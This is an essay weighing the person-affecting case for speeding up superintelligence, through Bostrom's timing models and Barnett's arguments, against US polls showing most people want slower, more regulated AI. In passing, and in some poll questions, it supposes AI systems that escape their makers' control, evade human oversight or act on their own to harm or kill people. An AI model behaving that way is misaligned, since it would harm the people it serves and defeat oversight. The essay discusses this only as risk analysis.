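# Do Living People's Wishes for Slower AI Count Against Speeding It Up for Their Benefit?

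## The case for speed on behalf of people alive today

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. People who want them to slow down mostly fear that a system with goals its makers failed to control could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Others want the companies to hurry. Their reasons include profit and national rivalry, but also a moral concern for the living. Most people alive today will die of cancer, heart disease, dementia or some other ailment of age unless medicine gets much better within their lifetimes, and superintelligence might bring that improvement. The acceleration argument holds that advanced AI should arrive soon, or that nobody should delay it, because present people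 (everyone alive now, as opposed to people who may be born later) would gain from it.

Polls in the United States, Britain and elsewhere find that most people would like AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules, so the people whom faster AI is meant to benefit do not seem to want it. Whether this counts against the argument for speed depends partly on what the polls measure and partly on what makes something good for a person, which is an old question in moral philosophy.

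This form of the argument for acceleration takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, in this case those alive now. Anyone who counts only these people has to weigh the benefits of each year of delay against the deaths during that year. Someone who also counts the people who might live in later centuries will see human extinction as a loss far greater than eight billion deaths, and may accept very long delays to make it slightly less likely.

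### Bostrom's surgery analogy

The most detailed version of the argument is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His earlier work makes him a slightly surprising author for it. In 2003 he argued that, if future generations count, even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) did a lot to make the danger of AI a respectable subject. In the 2026 paper he sets future generations aside and asks what timing would be best for people alive today.

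Bostrom thinks fast AI development is more like bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live some months, with a small but growing chance of death each day. With it, he may die during surgery, but if he survives he gets many more years in better health. The roulette comparison is misleading because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas nobody alive is safe, since about 170,000 people die every day. The patient's other questions also apply to AI, such as whether a more skilful surgeon might be available next year and what he would lose by waiting.

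The arithmetic begins with a crude choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Let x be the catastrophe risk, which is the probability that the launch kills everyone (or, more generally, the expected share of people it kills). Launching raises the average person's remaining life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds the result. For life with superintelligence, he uses 1,400 years, supposing that it would produce medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate is 0.05% to 0.08% a year, and someone who faced a constant 0.07% a year would live about 1/0.0007,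 or roughly 1,400, more years on average. Launching now therefore gives more expected years of life than never launching if the risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400; replacing the 40 with 50 only lowers it to 96%. When Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would add only 20 years, replacing the 1,400 with 60, the threshold drops to 33%, or to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good. A reader who doubts the medicine therefore has little reason to trust the 97%, though even a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is far higher than most people would tolerate. In the comments under the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had picked the 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model. The inequality also treats the thousandth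 extra year as worth as much as the first. Bostrom points out that few people value their lives that way, and that hardly anyone would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

Bostrom then lets safety improve with time, since nobody faces a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Each year of waiting cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, while people go on dying at the usual rate. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20%, a little over nine years for 50%, and zero for 5%. Discounting future years at 3% annually lengthens the first two delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years. The best delay is often shorter when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little, and when it improves very fast, because most of the improvement comes early. Delays of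 several decades or more are best mainly when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly. A further model separates the time before superintelligence is technically possible from a pause afterwards, and assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. The best plan in that model, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

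Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and a clumsy pause could shift the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban. In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he described the person-affecting view as one possible component of a more complicated ethical position, worth working out separately.

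### What a year of delay has to buy

Underneath the tables there is a simple rule, and it is easier to argue about than the tables are. Take one person whose chance of dying from ordinary causes in the coming year is d. A launch today goes well with probability 1 − p, where p is the present catastrophe risk. A launch a year from now goes well with probability 1 − p + c, where c is the cut in risk that the extra year has brought, but the person must live to see it, and the chance of that is 1 − d. If all that matters is coming out alive on the far side of the launch, waiting is better when

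(1 − d)(1 − p + c) > 1 − p

which rearranges to c > d(1 − p)/(1 − d). For most people d is small, so this is very nearly c > d(1 − p), and if p is small too it is nearly c > d. That is the break-even rule: a year's delay is worth it to a person, roughly, if it cuts catastrophe risk by more than that person's chance of dying in the year.

Roughly 1% of people die each year (more exactly 0.76%, or about 62 million people at 170,000 deaths a day). For the average person, a year's delay is just about worth it if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, but not if it cuts it only to 9.5%. The reduction needed is smaller when the launch is more dangerous. At a risk of 50%, half a percentage point is enough, because half of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway. The reduction needed also varies greatly from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old needs less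 than a tenth of a percentage point to make the delay worthwhile, while an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying this year needs nearly five points.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) reached the same condition for humanity as a whole, which is to wait until the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly background risk. The background risk in that model is the chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity, with an illustrative value of 0.1% a year. If the catastrophe risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, the condition is met when that risk reaches about 1%. If the background risk is instead an ordinary person's 1% yearly chance of death, the condition is met at about 9%. This substitution accounts for most of the difference between cautious and hasty conclusions in this debate. Binder worried that actors who care about their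 own survival would rationally take larger gambles than would be best for humanity.

The rule also explains why Bostrom's first timing model produces short delays. The model uses a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years of life. Real death rates start much lower and climb with age. Replacing 2.5% with 1% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to between eight and nine years, for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year. This correction is rough, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but it suggests that anyone who accepts the reasoning could accept much longer delays than the published tables imply.

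### Barnett's version

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the economy. He endorses the acceleration argument himself and intends it as a guide to policy. He expects AI to bring faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider range of products to billions of living people. He concentrates on these near-term effects because he thinks they are the only ones anyone can predict. He observes that nobody would choose a housing policy or go to war based on a calculation about the next billion years.

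He has an answer to those who say that extinction is a special case. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a dead planet, and so cost the universe everything that people and their descendants could have become. AI systems that killed everyone would still be there afterwards, and would probably build a civilisation of their own. On Barnett's account that would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but a disaster of that size, which he can then weigh against the lives that faster medicine would save. (This step depends on a civilisation of AIs having some value, and plenty of people would dispute that. A reader who already holds the person-affecting view doesn't need it.)

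Barnett says that delaying AI by one year would clearly be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He says a ten-year delay that lowered it by only one point would not be, because nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in the meantime. Both verdicts agree with the break-even rule by a wide margin. The rule requires a one-year delay to lower the probability by about one point, a tenth of the reduction in his first example, and it requires a ten-year delay to lower it by far more than one point. His figure of nearly a billion looks high, since about 620 million people would die over ten years at the present rate, but the difference doesn't change either verdict.

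He favours speed because of two factual beliefs. He thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects the same to happen with AI. But nobody could fix a failure that killed everyone, so the comparison supports his case only if the dangerous faults show up first in smaller accidents.

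Much of the dispute is factual, and two people can share person-affecting premises, apply the same test and still disagree about a pause. In the comments under Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Barnett proposed that a one-year pause must reduce the risk from AI by more than the yearly death rate, which he put at 0.7%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked at OpenAI and wanted a pause, agreed that this was the right test for people who mostly care about present humans. But he thought that a year's pause at about the time AI reaches human level would improve the odds by ten percentage points or more, enough to justify it even for the sake of an elderly relative with cancer. Barnett thought so large a reduction unlikely because he put the total risk at not much more than 10%. He granted that a pause might reduce the risk by more than 0.7 points, but doubted the reasons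 people had given for expecting it to.

### What is good for a person, and what a person wants

The argument so far does not account for what living people say they want. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised this point in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and even a world they can understand. Whether this is a serious objection depends on what welfare is, and philosophers have three main theories of it.

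Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering, so a woman's wish for slower AI matters to her welfare only if it affects how she feels. If AI speeds up and she worries about it, the worry is bad for her, but if she never finds out, the frustrated wish does her no harm. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes better to the extent that they get what they want, so speeding up AI can be worse for the woman even if she never finds out. Defenders of objective goods hold that some things, such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. They may count control over one's own life as one of several such goods, which gives wishes some importance.

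Bostrom's calculations do not require a choice between these theories, since a long and healthy life usually scores well on each. How steeply he discounts later years and how quickly extra years lose their value are meant to reflect how people feel about the length and timing of their own lives, and he takes the figure for the second from health economics. The formulas leave out what people want to happen with AI, which he notes in a footnote may differ from what would be best for them.

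"What people want" is ambiguous. Suppose a man of 60 tells a pollster that AI should slow down. That is his stated preference. His revealed preference is what his choices and spending suggest he wants, which may be different. For example, he might spend his savings on a risky experimental treatment in the hope of living a few more years. His informed preference is what he would want if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. Pollsters can't observe this directly, so any claim about it is partly a guess.

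It also matters why he wants AI to slow down. If he thinks a slower pace will keep him alive, his wish is an instrumental preference, a wish for a means to something else, and it is only as good as the belief behind it. If he wants the slower pace for his grandchildren's sake, or because he thinks human beings should stay in charge of the world, his wish is an external preference, one about other people or the world rather than his own life. Preference theorists disagree about whether satisfying external preferences makes a person's own life better.

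### The challenge to the acceleration argument

With these terms in hand, the objection from the polls can take the form of a short argument:

1. A person's life goes better to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants.
2. An outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for people alive now.
3. Most people alive now want AI to develop more slowly.
4. So slower AI is, to that extent, better.

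Advocates of speed themselves introduce the second premise, which makes the argument harder for them to dismiss. But the conclusion is weaker than it may look. The people who want slower AI presumably also want not to die of cancer, and delay may frustrate that wish. Getting from "most people" to "better" also requires an assumption about how strong people's wishes are, since a mild wish in many people might weigh less than a desperate one in a few.

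People who think that only interests count, not opinions, reject the first premise. They think a person's good consists of pleasure, or of things like health and long life, and that a poll answer is at most evidence of it. They can fully accept the third premise and still favour speed. People who count wishes directly accept all three premises, and therefore the conclusion. An advocate of speed who shares their theory of welfare has to show that living people's other wishes, above all the wish to go on living, outweigh their wish for slower AI.

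A third group would keep the second premise but amend the first so that only informed preferences count. The third premise then no longer supports the conclusion, because polls measure what people say they want now. The argument would instead need the premise that most people would still want slower AI if they understood what was at stake. That could well be true, but the polls alone do not establish it.

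The last group, who treat wishes as consent, don't need the first premise. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even when the operation would do the patient good, and on this view a public that does not want rapid AI has refused in a similar way. The third premise still matters to them, and so does whether a poll answer amounts to a refusal. But they conclude that imposing the risk would be wrong, not that slower AI would be better for anyone. The second premise makes little difference to their case, since only people who already exist can give or withhold consent.

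## What polls have found about the pace of AI

The challenge to the acceleration argument depends on the premise that most people alive now want AI to develop more slowly. Some pollsters ask whether AI is moving too fast, some whether the government should regulate it more, and a few whether companies should stop building more powerful systems. A person can say yes to one of these questions and no to another. Someone may want the government to test every new model and still hope that better ones arrive soon, or may want companies to slow down but trust no regulator to make them. Support for a halt ranges from about a fifth of Americans to nearly two-thirds, depending on how the pollster describes it and what other options the poll includes.

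### Judgments of pace

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among party supporters, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27% of adults thought the speed was about right. By then, leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Trump had opposed one for fear of losing ground to China.

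The Pew Research Center got almost the same main result from a larger sample seven months earlier. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February, 63% of 5,119 adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% were not sure.

YouGov asked twice in a month for *The Economist*. In the poll of 9 to 11 May 2026, 71% said AI was advancing too fast, and in the poll of 29 May to 1 June, 65% did. The second poll had 1,604 respondents, as Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, notes. The two questions were similar rather than identical, so the drop of six points is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. In the later poll the parties were also much closer together than AP-NORC found them in September, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI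 was moving too quickly. A Fox News poll from the start of the year asked voters about the *use* of AI, not its development. Six in ten said it was moving too quickly and one in three said the pace was about right, according to Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*

In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast (*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*).

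| Poll of Americans | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | not given |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | not given |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare, because both include people who were unsure. Between them, "too fast" rose 14 points and "about right" fell 11, while the share who want AI to move faster stayed tiny. Different organisations drew the samples and worded the questions, so the true size of the shift is uncertain, but "too fast" probably did rise, since the 2026 polls all put it at 60% or more.

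But YouGov found a much higher number in a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, covered in DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023). YouGov asked directly about slowing down, and 72% preferred to slow the development of AI while 8% preferred to speed it up, according to the Sentience Institute. On a more detailed version of the question, the figures were 72% and 15%. The gap between the 49% and the 72%, both from 2023, is wider than the apparent change over the following three years, so a rising trend in judgments of pace does not show that the wish for a slowdown is new.

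Other measures have mostly become more negative over the same period. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March 2026, up from 44% in April 2025. In at least one exception, Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, which was down from 31% a year before but still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Meanwhile, Pew found that chatbot use rose from a third of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although it had changed the question slightly.

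Quinnipiac University's March poll of 1,397 adults also asked how the pace of AI development compared with what people had expected. It was faster than expected for 51%, about as fast for 38%, and not as fast for 8%. These answers show whether people were surprised, but not whether they welcomed the pace, since someone delighted by AI's progress would give the same answer as someone appalled by it.

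The answer "too fast" is ambiguous because people can give it for different reasons. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and that he could picture driverless trucks on the interstate day and night. If he wants AI to slow down for that reason, his wish is an instrumental preference, and a generous enough plan for displaced drivers might remove it. Others may be worried about their children's schooling or about losing control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

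### Speed against care

Respondents give up nothing by saying that AI is moving too fast, so some pollsters have named a drawback of slower development and asked whether people would accept it.

In 2025, Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with keeping the United States ahead in technology, to poll Americans on the pace of AI. Respondents chose between maintaining government rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI capabilities more slowly, and developing them as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was nearly as high among Republicans and independents (79%) as among Democrats (88%).

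These people also cared about progress. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The 80% would accept a slower pace to keep safety rules, but that doesn't show they want slowness for its own sake, and presumably many would be pleased to have the rules without the delay. The question also referred to *maintaining* rules, without specifying which, so favoring speed meant wanting to take a protection away.

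The 2025 Axios Harris poll mentioned a downside of slower AI development closer to the one that concerns Bostrom and Barnett. According to Axios' *Americans to business*, 77% of Americans wanted companies to take their time with AI and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% preferred fast development that would bring breakthroughs sooner, even with mistakes along the way. The figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they were unsure. Support for the slower approach ranged from 63% among millennials to 91% among baby boomers, an age pattern that matters for the question of who stands to gain most.

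Between 12 and 15 December 2025, Fox News pollsters asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose rapid advancement.

Three pollsters each gave a different reason for haste, and each found a majority of about 80% for caution. It would be hard to argue from these results that Americans want AI as soon as possible. But all three questions paired the slow option with something attractive, such as safety rules or getting things right, and two paired the fast option with an explicit drawback. A respondent who cares about safety and has no view about pace would pick the slow option every time. Those who argue for acceleration also say that millions of people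 will die in each year of waiting, and the word "breakthroughs" understates those stakes. None of the three questions mentioned deaths, either from disease during a delay or from AI without one.

Most Americans expect AI to help medical research, so the wish for caution does not simply reflect ignorance of the main benefit. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what effects people expect AI to have over the next ten years in 13 areas, including jobs, privacy, the economy and the arts. Medical research was the only area in which more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). In the same survey wave, of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Since 57% and 65% add up to 122%, at least a fifth of the sample must have held both opinions. The survey had no question about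 how they thought regulation would affect medical research.

### Wanting rules

Support for more regulation is at least as broad as the feeling that AI is moving too fast. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its survey in June and July 2026, 68% of 1,320 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Among Democrats, 80% said too little, as did 58% of Republicans. The overall share saying too little was up from 65% in the earlier survey, a rise that could be due to chance. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, compared with 69% in April 2025. In a Fox News poll in May, nearly eight in ten registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as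 urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

An early survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a similar mood. It estimated that 70% of American adults wanted the government to regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 21% did not. At that time 72% also said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, so many people evidently wanted AI regulated without being frightened of it.

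In Pew's February survey, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten did not have much confidence in the companies either. The more natural reading of this distrust is that people want better regulation than they expect to get, though an advocate of speed might say it shows that they do not really want regulation.

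Whether people who want rules for AI also want slower AI depends on the rules. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) found that 86% of likely voters favour a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but this might hardly delay anything. In the same poll, 68% preferred formal safety review, which the question compared to drug approval, while 20% preferred light-touch oversight. A review like the one for new drugs could add years. The institute also asked about government testing of advanced models for national security risks. Told that critics thought such testing could slow American AI development, 59% of respondents supported it and 23% opposed it. Most polling on regulation can't establish that supporters had heard about a possible delay.

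So the polls on regulation support the third premise somewhat, but less than their large majorities suggest. Barnett could accept much of what these respondents want, as long as complying with the rules didn't take long.

### Slowing down or stopping

In September 2026 a CBS News poll tried to separate people who want AI development slowed from those who want it stopped. *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow it but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but there was also optimism about scientific advances.

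The AI Policy Institute's poll of 10 and 11 June 2026 shows how much the demand for a halt depends on the alternative. The institute wants stronger government oversight of advanced AI, and it drew its 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people volunteer to join, so its results deserve more caution than Pew's or AP-NORC's. The design was good, however. It described three policies and asked respondents to compare them two at a time:

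- *No regulation*: AI systems face no legal requirements, and users alone are responsible for illegal acts.
- *Guardrails*: companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from evading human control.
- *A ban*: building systems more powerful than today's is illegal for the time being, until more research has proved that they would be safe.

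In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, which the institute interprets more as a rejection of no regulation than as support for a ban.

Of the voters polled, 63% preferred banning more powerful AI to leaving it unregulated, but only 21% preferred a ban to safety rules. At least 42% of respondents (63 minus 21) must therefore have chosen the ban over no regulation without preferring it to safety rules. A campaigner for a ban could truthfully cite the first figure, and an opponent could truthfully cite the second. For the argument about living people's wishes, the 21% figure is the better measure of how many want a halt. The 63% figure is still informative because it shows what many people would choose if they thought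 regulation was never going to come.

People can oppose data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, without wanting AI to stop. Annenberg found that the share who oppose new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61% between its two waves in 2026, a much larger change than on any of its questions about regulation. Quinnipiac University gave opponents a list of three reasons, and 72% picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list did not include slowing AI down, so some may have had that in mind as well, but objecting to a higher electricity bill does not express a view on superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute found that answers again depended on the alternative offered. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the other choice was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when it was data centres with guardrails.

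### Superintelligence

Most polls ask about "AI", which many respondents probably take to mean chatbots and the software they use at work. Bostrom's version of the acceleration argument concerns far more powerful AI, and people could easily want one kind and not the other.

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe, commissioned a survey on the pace of AI. Two years earlier, it had organised an open letter calling for a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4, which gathered more than 33,000 signatures. The pollster Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, including scientific discovery, strategic planning and the design of better AI.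 They also read that many researchers think such systems could follow human-level ones within months or even weeks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% of adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever (30%) or until developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The approaches were not exclusive, so many people evidently supported both. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

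The survey also asked about benefits, including one almost identical to the benefit in Bostrom's calculation. Asked about "ending disease, aging, and death", 58% said it was a good reason to develop superhuman AI and 22% said it was a bad one. A larger majority, 83%, thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, which would perform about as well as skilled human specialists. Some people seem to want cures but not an end to ageing, or they may doubt that anything could end it. The potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI for 66%, so many people must have accepted both the main argument for speed and the main argument against it.

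In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed. The statement came without a counterargument and is rather hard to disagree with, so the 82% probably overstates how many people would still agree after hearing a good case for moving faster.

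Most people who oppose superintelligence apparently don't expect it to kill them. In its poll at the end of May, YouGov presented Yudkowsky's claim, without naming him, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Some opponents may think extinction is possible but not certain, and others may object for unrelated reasons. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 65% thought that AI replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to develop it, nearly as many as the 66% who thought the same of extinction.

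Many respondents want someone to show that the technology is safe before it is launched, which is a much stricter standard than the one in Bostrom's paper. His calculations often favour launching while a substantial risk remains. In his example of an eight-month delay, the risk starts at 20% and is still nearly 19% at launch. A respondent who wants proof of safety would not accept that launch. About a third of the Future of Life Institute's sample would accept superhuman AI only once its makers had shown it to be controllable and safe, and their answers include no limit on how long they would wait.

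### Beyond the United States

The polls above cover only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people alive. The person-affecting view gives them no more weight than anyone else, and the third premise is about most people in the world. British surveys, like American ones, have generally found majorities for stricter rules. People in China and India, who make up more than a third of the world's population, have tended to be more hopeful about AI than Americans. If they also want it sooner, the premise could be false of the world even if it is true of the United States.

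However, people can be hopeful about AI without wanting it developed faster. The Americans who told Gallup that their country should have the most advanced AI were largely the same people who would accept slower progress to keep the safety rules, and a hopeful majority in India might accept the same trade if asked. The polls support the premise fairly clearly for the United States, where most adults think AI is moving too fast and most would accept delay in return for safety, but few prefer a ban to strict regulation. Extending the premise to all living people means guessing the views of several billion others, and general optimism about AI is poor evidence of whether they want it faster or slower.

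## The view that interests count and opinions do not

If only interests count, and a person's welfare is the length and quality of their life, the best date for superintelligence depends on how many people die each year, how dangerous the launch would be and how much medicine would improve. A poll in which 64% of Americans say that AI is developing too fast changes none of these. People who hold this view see such polls as they would see a patient's dread of heart surgery. A good surgeon will try to ease the dread because it is unpleasant, but nobody would treat it as evidence that the operation will go wrong or leave the patient worse off.

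This view doesn't require a low opinion of the public. Few people care about the speed of AI for its own sake. They care about what AI will do to them and their families, and favour whatever pace they think will turn out best. Even philosophers who think that welfare consists in getting what one wants can accept much of this. Thoma (2023) argues in *Merely Means Paternalist?* that such theories are plausible only if they count preferences about ultimate ends and not preferences about means, which may rest on false beliefs. The view also leaves open who should decide the pace of AI, since a surgeon can be sure that an operation is best and still need the patient's permission.

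### Why answers and interests come apart

Bostrom explains why he separates interests from opinions in footnote 14 of his paper. He has just concluded that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, and he warns in the footnote that what these groups say they want may not fit this pattern.

People may have different beliefs about how dangerous superintelligence is, how good life would be afterwards, or stranger matters that the paper leaves out, such as theology. They may care about other people, like an old man who would rather wait for his grandchild's sake, or have wishes about future generations. Some want AI sooner for glory, profit or influence. People can also misjudge their own interests, or adjust what they say to what seems socially acceptable.

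Only some of these reasons cast doubt on the answer itself. Someone who gives a pollster the respectable answer may not even be reporting a wish. The grandfather does report what he wants, but his answer isn't about his own life. Bostrom later considers counting the welfare of loved ones as part of a person's interests, but he expects this to make little difference, because younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake.

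People's differing beliefs are the best reason to model their interests separately from their opinions. Suppose a woman wants AI to slow down because she thinks it has a 30% chance of killing her. Bostrom's model already includes a number for that risk, so treating her wish as a further reason against speed would count the same danger twice. If 30% is far too high, it would also count her mistake. When interests are modeled separately, readers can put in their own estimate of the danger and see what follows.

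But a belief that differs from Bostrom's or Barnett's may still be right. If the public is right that AI is very dangerous and that waiting would make it safer, the break-even rule favours waiting, and someone who counts only interests should side with the majority. The footnote applies equally to polls that find enthusiasm, so an advocate of speed who dismisses the American results on these grounds can't then cite hopeful answers from India or China.

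### The attitude to risk inside the model

One kind of preference does enter Bostrom's calculation. The 97% threshold for launching now rather than never counts every year as equally valuable. Since few people value their lives that way, he goes on to replace the number of years, T, with a measure of what they are worth:

u(T) = T^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra years lose value. At γ = 0, they don't lose any. At 0.26, his middle figure, a life twice as long is worth 2^0.74, or about 1.67, times as much. A person with that γ would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, because half of 1.67 is less than 1. They would accept only if winning multiplied their remaining years by at least 2.6.

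With immediate death worth zero, launching now is better than never launching when

(1 − x) · 1,400^0.74 > 40^0.74

which holds for any risk x below about 93%. So the allowance for people's caution lowers the threshold by only four points. Bostrom's low and high values for γ, 0.15 and 0.35, give 95% and 90%. He mentions critics who think it wildly irresponsible to accept even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. For a person to refuse that gamble under this formula, 0.9 · 35^(1 − γ) would have to be less than 1, which requires a γ of about 0.97.

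Someone with a γ of 0.97 and 40 years left to live would give up almost 39 of those years to escape a 10% chance of dying today, which would be a very strange choice. One might conclude that anyone who refuses a 10% risk from AI is making a mistake.

I think that would be too quick, though, because the strangeness comes largely from the formula.

Under a power curve, doubling the length of a life always raises its value by the same proportion, so extra centuries always matter. If each year is instead worth 5.6% less than the one before, 40 years contain 90% of the value of an endless life. A person with 40 years left who values time this way would refuse any risk of death above 10%, however long a life they might gain. To escape a 10% chance of dying today, they would give up 11 of their 40 years, which is cautious but not absurd. Bostrom also tries a curve of this kind, but he chose a much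 slower decline to match the power curve.

The evidence on how people value extra years can't settle which curve is right over centuries. Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,300 people in Spain for *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, the working-paper version of a study that Bostrom cites. They asked one group how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in various states of poor health, and used the answers to predict the choices of a second group. A power curve predicted best, with an exponent of 0.65, which corresponds to Bostrom's high value for γ. But the longest life in the questions was about ten years, and Bostrom's calculation extends the curve to 1,400 years.

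The Spanish questions also involved no gambles, so, as Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues point out, the curve they found can't measure risk aversion. It reflects how people value the amount and timing of life. Any dislike of gambling with their lives would be in addition to this.

### Is caution a mistake?

Patients sometimes turn down the operation that offers them the longest life expectancy. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed people with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to risking immediate death. Surgery carried that risk, though it could offer a longer life expectancy than radiotherapy. Given their attitudes to the risk, radiotherapy appeared to be the better choice for several patients. Someone who measures welfare by expected years alone must say that these patients would be wrong to choose radiotherapy.

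Some of that reluctance may well be a mistake. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that people preferred surgery to radiotherapy more often when they read the probability of living rather than the probability of dying. A preference that depends on how a doctor words the same odds is a poor guide to anyone's interests.

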